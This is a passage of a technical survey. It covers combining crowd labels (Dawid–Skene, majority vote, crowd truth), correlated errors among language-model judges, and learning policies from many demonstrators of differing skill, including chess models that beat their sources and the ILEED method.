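Gao and Zhou compare the Dawid–Skene method with majority vote in two imagined crowds. In one, a few experts are always right and everyone else flips a coin. Majority vote works in a large crowd of this kind only if the number of experts is well above the square root of the crowd's size. With 100 experts among 10,000 labellers, it is wrong on about 16% of items. With ten experts, it is wrong on about 46%, nearly as bad as guessing. The Dawid–Skene method identifies the experts from their agreement with one another, and its error rate still shrinks exponentially as the number of experts grows.

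The other crowd breaks the model's assumptions. Suppose half the instructors are right 80% of the time on dry roads and guess on snowy ones, and the rest do the reverse. Only 100 of 10,000 clips show snow. The Dawid–Skene method gives each instructor one accuracy for all clips, so it rates the first half as more accurate because most clips are dry. It then relies on them for the snowy clips too, where they are guessing. Gao and Zhou's bound implies that, with probability at least 0.3, about a dozen or more labels are wrong, almost all of them on snowy clips, and hiring more instructors doesn't remove these errors. In a majority vote, by contrast, the average accuracy is 65% on every clip, so the share of errors with M instructors is at most exp(−M/25), or about six in a million with 300 instructors.

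Results on real data depend on which data sets researchers choose. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues compare error rates on three sets of labels from paid online workers.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging retrieved documents (TREC) | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| Recognising birds in photographs | 21.3% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Deciding whether one text implies another | 10.3% | 7.3% | 7.1% |

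*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) tested 19 data sets, including these three, and found a much smaller advantage. Majority vote averaged 82.0% accuracy and Dawid–Skene 83.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The document and bird tasks are two of the only three that Li and colleagues single out as successes for methods with confusion matrices. Workers on those tasks behaved very differently from one class to another, which a single accuracy figure per worker can't capture.

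Confusion matrices did badly where workers supplied too few labels or some classes were rare. In one task, 44 people sorted music clips into ten genres. A ten-class confusion matrix has 90 free parameters, but the average worker had labelled only 67 clips. Li and colleagues' own method estimates one reliability per worker and starts as if everyone had already labelled 15 or 30 items with a typical error rate, so a few unlucky answers can't ruin a worker's estimate. The method averaged 83.4% to 83.5% and was the only one to beat majority vote at their strictest significance level. Most of the data sets had at least five labels per item from mostly competent workers, where a plain vote is hard to improve on.

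### Difficulty and several kinds of skill

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items in a class as equally hard. Li and colleagues describe an alternative by Whitehill and colleagues, called GLAD, which borrows from the theory of school testing. It estimates a skill α for each labeller and an ease β for each item. For a yes/no question, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)).

An item with β near zero is so hard that everybody guesses, and a wrong answer to it barely lowers a labeller's estimated skill. GLAD averaged 83.1% on the 19 data sets, the same as Dawid–Skene, but its advantage over majority vote was more consistent and statistically significant. GLAD took over three hours on the largest set, while majority vote took 3.5 seconds.

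GLAD would not solve the problem of the snowy clips, because it still ranks the instructors in a single order. Welinder and colleagues, who collected the bird labels, helped develop models that describe each labeller by several numbers, so an instructor can be good on dry roads and poor on snow. Gao and Zhou suggest adding a hidden type for each labeller but leave open whether such a method would have any guarantee. The same idea applies to demonstrators, whose skill can vary from state to state.

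A further extension, "learning from crowds", trains a classifier on the clips themselves while estimating the labellers' reliability. If the classifier can recognise snow, it can use the labels on one clip as evidence about similar clips, even when different people labelled them. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues report that such joint methods often outperform methods that infer the labels first and then train a classifier. Joint methods need enough items to learn from, and the classifier can learn a mistake that many labellers make on the same kind of clip.

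### Shared errors

Recovering accuracy from agreement depends heavily on the independence assumption, and a fairly small violation can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose the two weaker instructors trained together and make some of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 60% of clips instead of 52%. Their correlation rises from 0.04 to 0.20. The formula now gives e₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.128, which makes the first instructor's accuracy 0.68. The other two come out at 0.72, so an increase of eight percentage points in one agreement rate has ranked the best instructor last. If the weaker two always gave the same answer, their estimated accuracy would be perfect and the first instructor's would be barely better than chance.

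With only three labellers, the correlations between them can't reveal whether two share mistakes, because three correlations always determine three accuracies exactly. A fourth labeller makes a check possible. If errors are independent, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other must give the same result however the four are split into pairs. If two labellers shared mistakes, the results would differ.

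No such check can detect a mistake that all the instructors make, such as missing the cyclist hidden behind the parked lorry. The hidden class that best explains their agreement is then "looks safe on the video", so the method will estimate how accurately they recognise what looks safe rather than what is safe.

When only some labellers share errors, a model can put them into groups. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues describe a two-level version in which each group has a hidden answer, which may be wrong, and its members' labels are independent given that answer. An algorithm first finds the groups from the correlations between labellers. In a simulation with 80 labellers in four groups, this method was more accurate than ignoring the groups. Because the simulated labellers did fall into groups, the test doesn't show how well the method works when labellers depend on each other in less orderly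 ways.

### Language models as labellers

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, for instance to judge which of two answers is better. Several models can cheaply label every item, which suits the Dawid–Skene method. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that models share training data and methods, so their errors may not be independent.

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) combined the judgements of eight to ten small models on three tests: spotting made-up statements in dialogues (HaluEval), judging whether answers are true (TruthfulQA), and predicting which reply a person preferred (Chatbot Arena). Its own method also uses the text of each question.

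| Test | Best single model | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | SkillAggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 76.6% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 69.8% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 64.7% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 64.4% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by less than a point each time. Using the text helped a lot only on HaluEval, where the small network that reads the text could apparently do some of the task itself. On TruthfulQA, the best single model beat every combination, although a user without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

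Removing a shared bias helped more than changing the weights. Some models on Chatbot Arena tended to prefer whichever reply came first. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results raised majority vote from 63.9% to 66.3%. Dawid–Skene then added only 0.1 points.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) later measured the dependence directly, and found that models often give the same wrong answer and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A panel of the best available models may therefore make less independent errors than a panel of weaker ones.

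A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent labellers: M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ). Nine labellers with ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to two independent ones, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an effective number of about two for a panel of nine models. Choosing the best model from each of seven families did no better, at 1.93. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time and majority vote 72.0%. Weighting the models by accuracies measured on known answers reached only 72.2%. Better estimates of accuracy would therefore have helped very little, because the models were failing on the same items.

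A majority vote can also be much less accurate than the best labeller, as in the example with three instructors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study presents as knowledge that voting fails to recover. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if the questions had four options, 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

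Forecasters' errors can also be correlated without a shared misconception, because they are partly luck. If three good forecasters all give an event a 50% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by the same amount. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, some of which may be due to this effect. The figures for people, 0.1 to 0.3, come from a different, earlier study, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

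*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between labellers. It uses an Ising model, which has a separate term for how strongly each pair of labellers tends to agree. Nine labellers have 36 such pairs, so the method needs more data than one that assumes labellers are independent. It still has to distinguish agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake, and items with known answers help most directly with that.

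### Is there one true answer?

Everything so far assumes that each item has a single correct class. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject this assumption for any task that involves interpreting meaning. They asked people which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. In one sentence, patients given gadolinium agents show signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some people chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and even experts couldn't say which one the sentence expressed.

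Stricter instructions can remove such disagreement without improving the labels. Aroyo and Welty cite a guide that told labellers to assume that geographical relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the chaos of "the nation's capital" counts as placing her there. Labellers who follow the guide will agree on a reading that few would choose themselves.

Experts may not give better labels than a crowd. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. Across all the relations, the crowd's accuracy was 81% and the experts' was 79%. Experts tended to mark relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't state. This is a reason to prefer ordinary readers for labelling what a text expresses, but not for diagnosing patients, where knowing more than the text states is an advantage.

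Aroyo and Welty's alternative, *crowd truth*, keeps the whole pattern of votes. It counts how many people chose each relation for a sentence, then divides each count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts to give the relation's score. The scores are useful for ranking sentences by clarity, but they aren't probabilities that the sentence expresses each relation, which is how Aroyo and Welty treat them. In one of their examples, a relation with eight of the 13 votes scores 0.95, and the scores of all the relations add up to more than 1. The raw share of votes, 62%, would be easier to interpret.

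*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) argues that majority voting produces artificial data that hides real ambiguity. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed labelling research from 2020 to 2025 and described a "consensus trap", in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise.

One reply is that the objection applies only to some tasks. Aroyo and Welty write that truth is "entirely relative" everywhere outside mathematics, which is a far broader claim than their experiments support. Whether a cyclist was behind the lorry, for example, doesn't depend on how many people think so. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues accept that subjective tasks, including some medical diagnoses, may have no objective answer.

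Another reply is that crowd truth also needs a standard. To filter out workers who click at random, Aroyo and Welty remove those who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. This protects a minority whose members agree with one another, but a single expert among novices could look just like a careless worker. The Dawid–Skene method can recognise the expert only if at least one other labeller is competent.

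The objection is still right that the Dawid–Skene method becomes too certain about ambiguous items. Suppose careful instructors are divided over a clip, with 60 out of 100 calling the gap safe, and the model estimates everyone's accuracy at 0.8. The 20 extra votes for "safe" each multiply the odds by 4, for a total of 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Adding labellers moves the probability even closer to 1, even if the share who answer "safe" stays at 60%. A program trained on that label rather than on the share of votes would treat the gap as unquestionably safe and would not learn that instructors disagree about it.

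The method can also remove a difference in values as if it were an error. It corrects for the cautious instructor's habit of calling 30% of safe gaps unsafe, even if the instructor judges distances accurately and is just less willing to risk a collision.

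## What does a learner get by copying everyone at once?

The simplest way to learn from many demonstrators is to train a policy on their pooled data by behaviour cloning. Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, this doesn't estimate anyone's accuracy. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the clone behaves like a demonstrator picked at random at the start of each episode. Its return is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. But a small change in how the clone chooses its actions can make it better or worse than every demonstrator.

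### A perfect clone is an average

Suppose demonstrator k recorded a share wₖ of the episodes and follows the policy πₖ, and everyone faces the same starting states. The clone predicts each action from h, the full history of the episode so far. Several demonstrators could have produced the same history, so the best prediction is a weighted average of their policies:

π̄(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) πₖ(a | h).

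P(k | h) is the probability that the history h came from demonstrator k. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to wₖ times the probability that demonstrator k would have taken all the actions in h.

Let Aₖ(t) be the product of the probabilities that demonstrator k gives to the first t actions of an episode. The clone's probability for action t is then Σₖ wₖAₖ(t) divided by Σₖ wₖAₖ(t − 1). Multiplying these fractions over a whole episode of T steps cancels each numerator with the next denominator and leaves Σₖ wₖAₖ(T). The environment responds to the clone as it does to the demonstrators, so for every trajectory τ

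P̄(τ) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(τ),

where Pₖ(τ) is the probability that demonstrator k produces τ.

The clone's expected return is therefore Σₖ wₖJₖ, where Jₖ is demonstrator k's expected return. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's expected return. The clone's probability of any event in an episode is likewise the weighted average of the demonstrators' probabilities. Suppose nine drivers each collide in one episode in 10,000 and a tenth collides in one in 100. If all ten contribute equally, the clone collides in about one episode in 900, and over 90% of those collisions come from copying the tenth driver. However, the clone never does anything that no demonstrator would do.

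Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the same limit for single decisions, assuming that all the experts face the same inputs equally often. They use "transcendence" to mean that a learner achieves a higher return than its best source, which an exact clone never does.

### A clone without a memory

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that a single policy that uses only the current state, and not the history, can match the average return of several policies when one of them is drawn at random for each episode. In each state, the single policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the pooled data for that state, which is what behaviour cloning learns. This gives the same expected number of visits to every state–action pair, and therefore the same average return, because the return is a sum of rewards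 for those pairs.

The trajectories can still be quite different. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose a driver decides once a second whether to pass the van, and always waits exactly 60 seconds before passing. If the state doesn't record how long the driver has waited, the clone passes with probability 1/61 at every decision. Its average wait is also 60 seconds, but it waits less than six seconds in 9% of episodes and more than two minutes in 14%.

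The equal return also depends on the state containing everything that affects the reward. Suppose three drivers each take one precaution when approaching a blind bend. The first sounds the horn, the second flashes the headlights at a later point in the approach, and the third opens a window to listen at a still later point. Any one precaution is enough. If the recorded state contains only position and speed, the clone takes each precaution with probability 1/3, regardless of whether it has already taken another. It therefore takes none in 8 episodes out of 27, although every driver took one. A clone that uses the full history takes exactly one every time, as the drivers did.

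### Turning the average into a vote

A program that samples actions from the clone can adjust a setting called the *temperature*, τ. This changes the probability of action a from p(a) to

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ).

A temperature of 1 leaves the clone's action probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1. In pooled data, that is the action demonstrators chose most often in the same situation, so a clone at near-zero temperature follows their majority vote.

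Suppose there are five possible actions, only one of which is right, and three demonstrators who contribute equally. In the first case, each demonstrator chooses the right action with probability 0.6 and each wrong action with probability 0.1. In the second case, two demonstrators share a misconception, so they choose the same wrong action with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. The third behaves as in the first case.

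| | Errors spread evenly | Two share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the right action in the pooled data | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Share of the most common wrong action | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Best demonstrator is right | 60% | 60% |
| Clone at temperature 1 is right | 60% | 27% |
| Clone at temperature 0.5 is right | 90% | 15% |
| Majority vote is right | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature helps only if the right action is already the most common one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when always choosing the experts' most common action does.

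The vote is always right in the first case because each demonstrator's errors vary from one occasion to the next, so a large data set shows the true proportions. But people often have fixed habits. If each of the three demonstrators always does the same thing in a given state, and is right in 60% of states, the vote combines only three choices per state and is right 72% of the time, with ties broken at random. Recording more people would improve this, but recording the same three for longer would not.

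Zhang and colleagues describe two situations in which the vote must succeed. In the first, a single expert is usually right but sometimes acts at random, so a learner can outperform the expert by leaving out the random actions. In the second, each specialist in a group knows the right action in their own area and acts at random elsewhere. If ten specialists each cover a tenth of the situations and there are again five actions, the right action gets 28% of the pooled choices and each wrong one gets 18%. The vote is therefore always right, although each specialist is right only 28% of the time. But if the nine non-specialists chose one particular wrong action 30% of the time instead of 20%, and the other four equally often, the vote would always be wrong. Weighting votes by accuracy could prevent that, but the clone counts every recording equally.

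Voting also removes the guarantee about events. Suppose every driver passes 60% of parked vans and waits behind the rest, and one pass in 10,000 ends in a collision. The voting clone passes every van. It may save enough time to get a higher return than any driver, but its collision rate is two-thirds higher than theirs.

Voting separately at each step can also combine incompatible plans. At the blind bend, a third of the drivers sound the horn, a third flash the headlights and a third open the window. Most drivers skip each precaution, so a clone that sees only position and speed never takes any of them. Giving the clone the full history prevents this, but the clone still may not follow the most popular plan. If 60% of drivers turn left and then split evenly among three routes, while 40% turn right and all take the same route, the clone turns left and follows a route that only 20% chose.

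### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Zhang and colleagues tested voting on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained three models of 50 million parameters each on human games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games for the period they used. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game, without the board or the players' ratings as input. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

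At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. At the original temperature, none of the models outperformed the players they were trained on.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated probability of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weaker players often lose through occasional blunders, which a vote removes if different people make different ones.

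The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from combining people. A low temperature would also remove one player's occasional slips, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on a single player for comparison.

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports a similar effect from an earlier project. Nine models were each trained on players in a narrow band of ratings, and every model played better than the players in its band. The paper compares the weakest model to a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. But some mistakes are so common that the models still make them. In one position, only the models for players rated about 1500 or more avoid predicting a tempting but wrong pawn move. When a player makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter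 of the time.

#### Why diversity matters

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its sources were too alike. They think a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. To test this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in about 3,000 common positions per data set. Choices varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500.

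Three data sets give only limited evidence of a cause, and the common positions came mostly from openings and endgames. The measure also counts any variety, including a choice between two good openings, whereas voting needs variety among the errors. Another possible explanation is that a model with 50 million parameters is too small to play much above 1500. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *Mixture of Masters*. They further trained several models of that size on grandmasters' games, and those that started from a model trained on Lichess players of every rating played clearly better than those that started from Zhang and colleagues' models.

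Frisoni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether pooling hides useful differences between players. They trained separate models on ten grandmasters, then joined the best five with a *router*, a small network that chooses which two to rely on. A win counted 100 points and a draw 50. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the starting model averaged 54 points, the separate grandmaster models 58 to 66, and the combined model about 69. The combined model also beat a model trained on all the grandmasters' games pooled together. Every model played its most probable move, so the pooled model was already taking a vote among the grandmasters.

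To check that the gain didn't come just from having five models, Frisoni and colleagues built other combinations from random divisions of the same games. These played worse, but style may not be the reason, since each separate model predicted its own grandmaster's moves only about 1.7 percentage points better than the others did, on average. Illegal moves mattered more, ending 13% to 22% of the separate models' games. Preventing them added 11 to 15 points to the scores of the best five, so part of the combined model's advantage may come from making fewer illegal moves. None of the models played nearly as well as the grandmasters they copied.

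### Three ways to do better than every source

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform all its sources. In *denoising*, a vote removes scattered errors. *Selection* happens when people contribute more on the subjects they know best. In *generalisation*, the model answers a question that no source could answer by combining what several of them know.

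They tested all three with invented facts, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs using templates such as "The {relation} of {head} is {tail}", filled in with fictional names. The researchers then trained language models on these paragraphs and asked them to complete the true facts.

#### Denoising

In the first test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had a fixed false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model reached more than 80% accuracy when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts, as expected from imitation.

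A vote can succeed even when experts know so little because their wrong answers are spread over many options. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the true answer, while the other 80 split their votes among many people, countries or occupations. If there were only five possible answers, each would get about 20 votes and the model would learn nothing. The experts' false beliefs were also independent of one another, which is often not true of real people's.

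#### Selection

Selection can help even without a vote. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time about law and 30% about medicine, and another has the reverse accuracies. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each subject, both get 60%. Suppose also that they write the same amount, each with 80% of their text on their own subject. The law expert then supplies 80% of the text on law, so the clone's answers on law are right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, and so are its answers on medicine.

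This is consistent with the result that a clone only matches the average, because each expert's own text is also right 78% of the time. Experts mostly choose subjects they know, so the clone has an advantage only when someone else chooses the questions.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the clone can outperform both on a test only if

E[ (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0.

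Here rₐ(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x, g(a | x) is the probability that a piece of text on x came from a, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to write more about it. In the example, the expression is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both subjects.

In the proof, the clone's advantage over a is the average of g(b | x)(r_b(x) − rₐ(x)), and its advantage over b has the same form. Both must be positive for the clone to beat both experts, and adding them gives the condition. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the sum can be positive when one advantage is negative. For example, if a is always right, b is always wrong and a writes 80% of the text on every question, the sum is 0.6, but the clone is right only 80% of the time and so does worse than a.

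In the second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert different strengths. A model trained on the writing of experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could be nearly perfectly accurate, if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues don't report giving the experts the same false beliefs, so denoising may account for part of this result.

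Selection has to be much stronger to overcome a misconception that everyone else shares. If one person in 100 knows the right answer and the other 99 all give the same wrong one, the right answer wins the vote only if that person writes more than 99 times as much about the question as each of the others.

#### Generalisation

In the third experiment, the model had to combine two facts to answer each question. For example, to give the birthplace of a book's author, it might need one expert's knowledge of who wrote the book and another's knowledge of where the author was born. The training data included 80,000 examples that combined facts, but each used only one expert's knowledge. On questions that needed two experts, a one-billion-parameter model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as guessing the most common answer of the right type.

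Rephrasing the single facts in different ways raised accuracy to 37%, and writing out the intermediate answer first raised it to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out this answer turns the task into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step. The result about averages does not cover questions like these, since the training data contain no answers to them, and the model's behavior depends on how it extends patterns to new cases.

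### Language models trained on contradictory answers

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about short passages. But those models had learned from vast amounts of text, so there was no individual source to compare them with. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) ran a more controlled test, training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

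An exact clone would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% of the probability shared between it and all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. When one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, models of four sizes gave the correct solution 43% to 49%. These figures fell below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were shorter. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast, giving the correct solution 54% to 57% when errors were random and 49% to 51% when they followed a consistent rule.

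The difference was larger when the models generated answers by choosing the most probable text at each step. On 500 test problems, the 86-million-parameter model was right 52.8% of the time after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule. A vote would show the same pattern, because random errors spread the wrong half of the probability over many answers, while a consistent rule concentrates it on one answer that can compete with the correct one. When the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model scored the wrong solution higher than the correct one in 90% of comparisons.

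Krestnikov first interpreted this kind of result as evidence that truth is easier for a model to compress than scattered falsehood. In an experiment with small models, going from one false rule to two raised the share of comparisons that the correct solution won from 47% to 79%, but its total probability stayed at 48%. The second rule had only divided the probability of error between two wrong solutions, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim. In another experiment, which remains unexplained, a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution, and a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 56% of the probability. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether an error survives.

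Shared errors also occur in ordinary training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can repeat factual errors from the text they learn from, and that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions. Unlike lowering the temperature, that later training adds information about which answers people consider right.

### When the average action is a bad action

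Steering angles and robot movements are continuous, so two demonstrators almost never choose exactly the same value, and the learner can't take a simple vote. Training with squared error, known as *regression*, makes the policy predict the mean action, like the one that sent the car into the corner of the van.

Datres and colleagues tested regression on four simulated navigation tasks in which expert paths took between 2 and 16 different routes around obstacles. Regression averaged the routes, which produced a path between them that failed every time. The researchers then trained a real surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two ways. Regression again succeeded 0% of the time, while a policy that had settled on just one of the two ways succeeded 85% of the time.

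A *generative policy* avoids outputting the mean action by sampling a whole action from a learned distribution, but it can also produce actions that lie between two good ones. On the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, these policies reproduced nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time. A smooth function that turns random numbers into actions must cross the gaps between routes, so some samples land in them. Making the function change more sharply reduces these failures.

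Such failures are rare in the standard tests of robot learning. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with generative policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both. The generative policies beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that required high precision. On three tasks, replacing a sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered the success rate by only two to four percentage points.

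Pan and colleagues conclude that the ability to represent several choices doesn't explain the success of generative policies. In one precise task, hanging up a tool, they replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The generative policy's lead fell from 20 percentage points to 8. Variety in the human demonstrations may explain part of the original lead, although the new recordings could also have been easier to learn from for other reasons.

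These benchmarks are little guide to pooled data from people who really disagree, because they contain few distinct alternatives. Datres and colleagues grouped similar states and counted the separate clusters among the actions that followed. They found an average of 1.0 to 1.2 clusters in five standard simulated benchmarks, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the tissue recordings, depending on how many future actions they included. An engineer could run the same check before choosing regression, but would need enough recordings of similar states to detect more than one cluster.

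## How can a policy and each demonstrator's skill be learned together?

A clone trained on pooled data gives a novice's recording the same weight as an expert's. The Dawid–Skene method avoids this problem for labels by estimating the correct answers and each labeller's accuracy together. Four methods apply the same idea to demonstrations: ILEED (Beliaev and colleagues), VILD (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2020, *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*), IRLEED (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*) and LEOS-IL (Pan and colleagues, *Imitating the Imperfect*). All four use the identity of each recording's demonstrator but don't need ratings of the demonstrators' skill. They differ mainly in their assumptions about what weak demonstrators do wrong.

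| Method | Assumed fault | Measure of skill | Does the learner have to practise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILEED | Sometimes chooses an action at random | How closely the person follows the best policy, overall or in each state | No |
| VILD | Aims for the best action but misses | Typical size of the miss | Yes |
| IRLEED | Pursues a slightly wrong reward, more or less erratically | Error in the reward, and consistency | Optional |
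| LEOS-IL | Sometimes follows an inferior policy, the same one for everybody | Share of actions that come from the best policy | Yes |

### How ILEED works

ILEED represents each state and each demonstrator with a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Each position stands for a skill that the method learns on its own. A state's embedding, f(s), gives the importance of each skill in that state. A demonstrator's embedding, ωᵢ, gives that person's ability at each skill.

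1. To find how well demonstrator i suits state s, ILEED multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns this total into an expertise level ρᵢ(s) between 0 and 1.
2. It predicts the demonstrator's action as a mixture of the best policy π and a random choice among all |A| actions: πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|.
3. It adjusts the policy and both sets of lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

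For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, step 2 keeps the best policy's typical actions but spreads them more widely as a demonstrator's expertise falls.

Beliaev and colleagues illustrate ILEED with three actions and two demonstrators. In one state, the best policy chooses the first action 80% of the time. The first demonstrator does the same, but the second chooses it only 40% of the time, so a policy cloned from their pooled data would choose it 60% of the time. ILEED can recover the 80% by assigning the first demonstrator an expertise level of nearly 1 and the second a level of 0.14. In another state, the roles are reversed. The recovered policy and expertise levels together fit the data better than a single averaged policy, with an average log-probability of −0.807 per action instead of −0.865.

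### Why a weaker policy can fit as well

The mixture in step 2 has more than one solution. Suppose the best policy always passes a parked van, and two drivers have expertise levels of 0.6 and 0.3. With only two possible actions, they pass 80% and 65% of the time. A policy that passes 80% of the time gives the same figures if the drivers' levels are 1 and 0.5. In general, ILEED can mix some random choice into the policy and divide everyone's expertise by the same constant without changing any prediction, so more recordings can't settle which version is right.

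Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is identifiable if the state embeddings are already known and overlap in a suitable way. If a snowy bend requires the skills of a snowy straight road plus those of a dry bend, its embedding is the sum of the other two, and a driver's odds of expertise there are the product of the driver's odds on those two roads. A driver with an expertise level of 0.6 on both has odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 on the snowy bend, which is a level of 0.69. A driver with a level of 0.3 on both has a level of 0.16 on the snowy bend.

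A false explanation might raise the levels in the two simpler states by a third, to 0.8 and 0.4. The sum rule would then put the drivers at 0.94 and 0.31 on the snowy bend. These levels are 1.4 times the first driver's true level but twice the second's, so no single constant for the bend works for both. With only two drivers, another set of constants might still fit, but each additional driver adds an equation they must satisfy.

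The proof also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state and that their errors follow the model. In practice, ILEED has to learn the embeddings. In three of their four experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each person a single expertise level for all states, because letting it vary by state didn't help. The proof doesn't cover this version, since one constant can rescale everyone's expertise in every state.

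This ambiguity is often harmless. Mixing in random choice doesn't change which action is most probable, so a learner that always takes the most probable action behaves the same under all these explanations. But the same reasoning weakens the case for estimating skill. If people's only fault were random choice, a clone that follows the majority would still find the best policy's most probable action, given enough recordings. Under ILEED's assumptions, knowing who is skilled therefore helps mainly when data are scarce or when the learner samples its actions.

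### What ILEED achieved

Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED on small grid worlds with ten simulated demonstrators, who mixed a trained policy with random actions. In a task with obstacles to avoid, ILEED scored 0.91 and behaviour cloning 0.18 when one demonstrator was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. When all ten followed the trained policy 99% of the time, ILEED still scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.63. Those ten demonstrators were almost equally skilled, so part of ILEED's advantage must come from something other than estimating skill. The random term in its model may also help by keeping the policy from fitting stray actions.

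The result also depends on the starting values, so the researchers ran the training 20 times and kept the solution with the highest likelihood. In another set of trials on the obstacle task, a single run beat the average demonstrator in 37% of trials. The best of 20 runs beat the average demonstrator in 84% of trials and the best demonstrator in 29%.

The main test with human data used Robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations. Six people each remotely guided a simulated arm 50 times to place a square nut on a rod. Robomimic labels two of them "better", two "okay" and two "worse". The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the learned policy succeeded.

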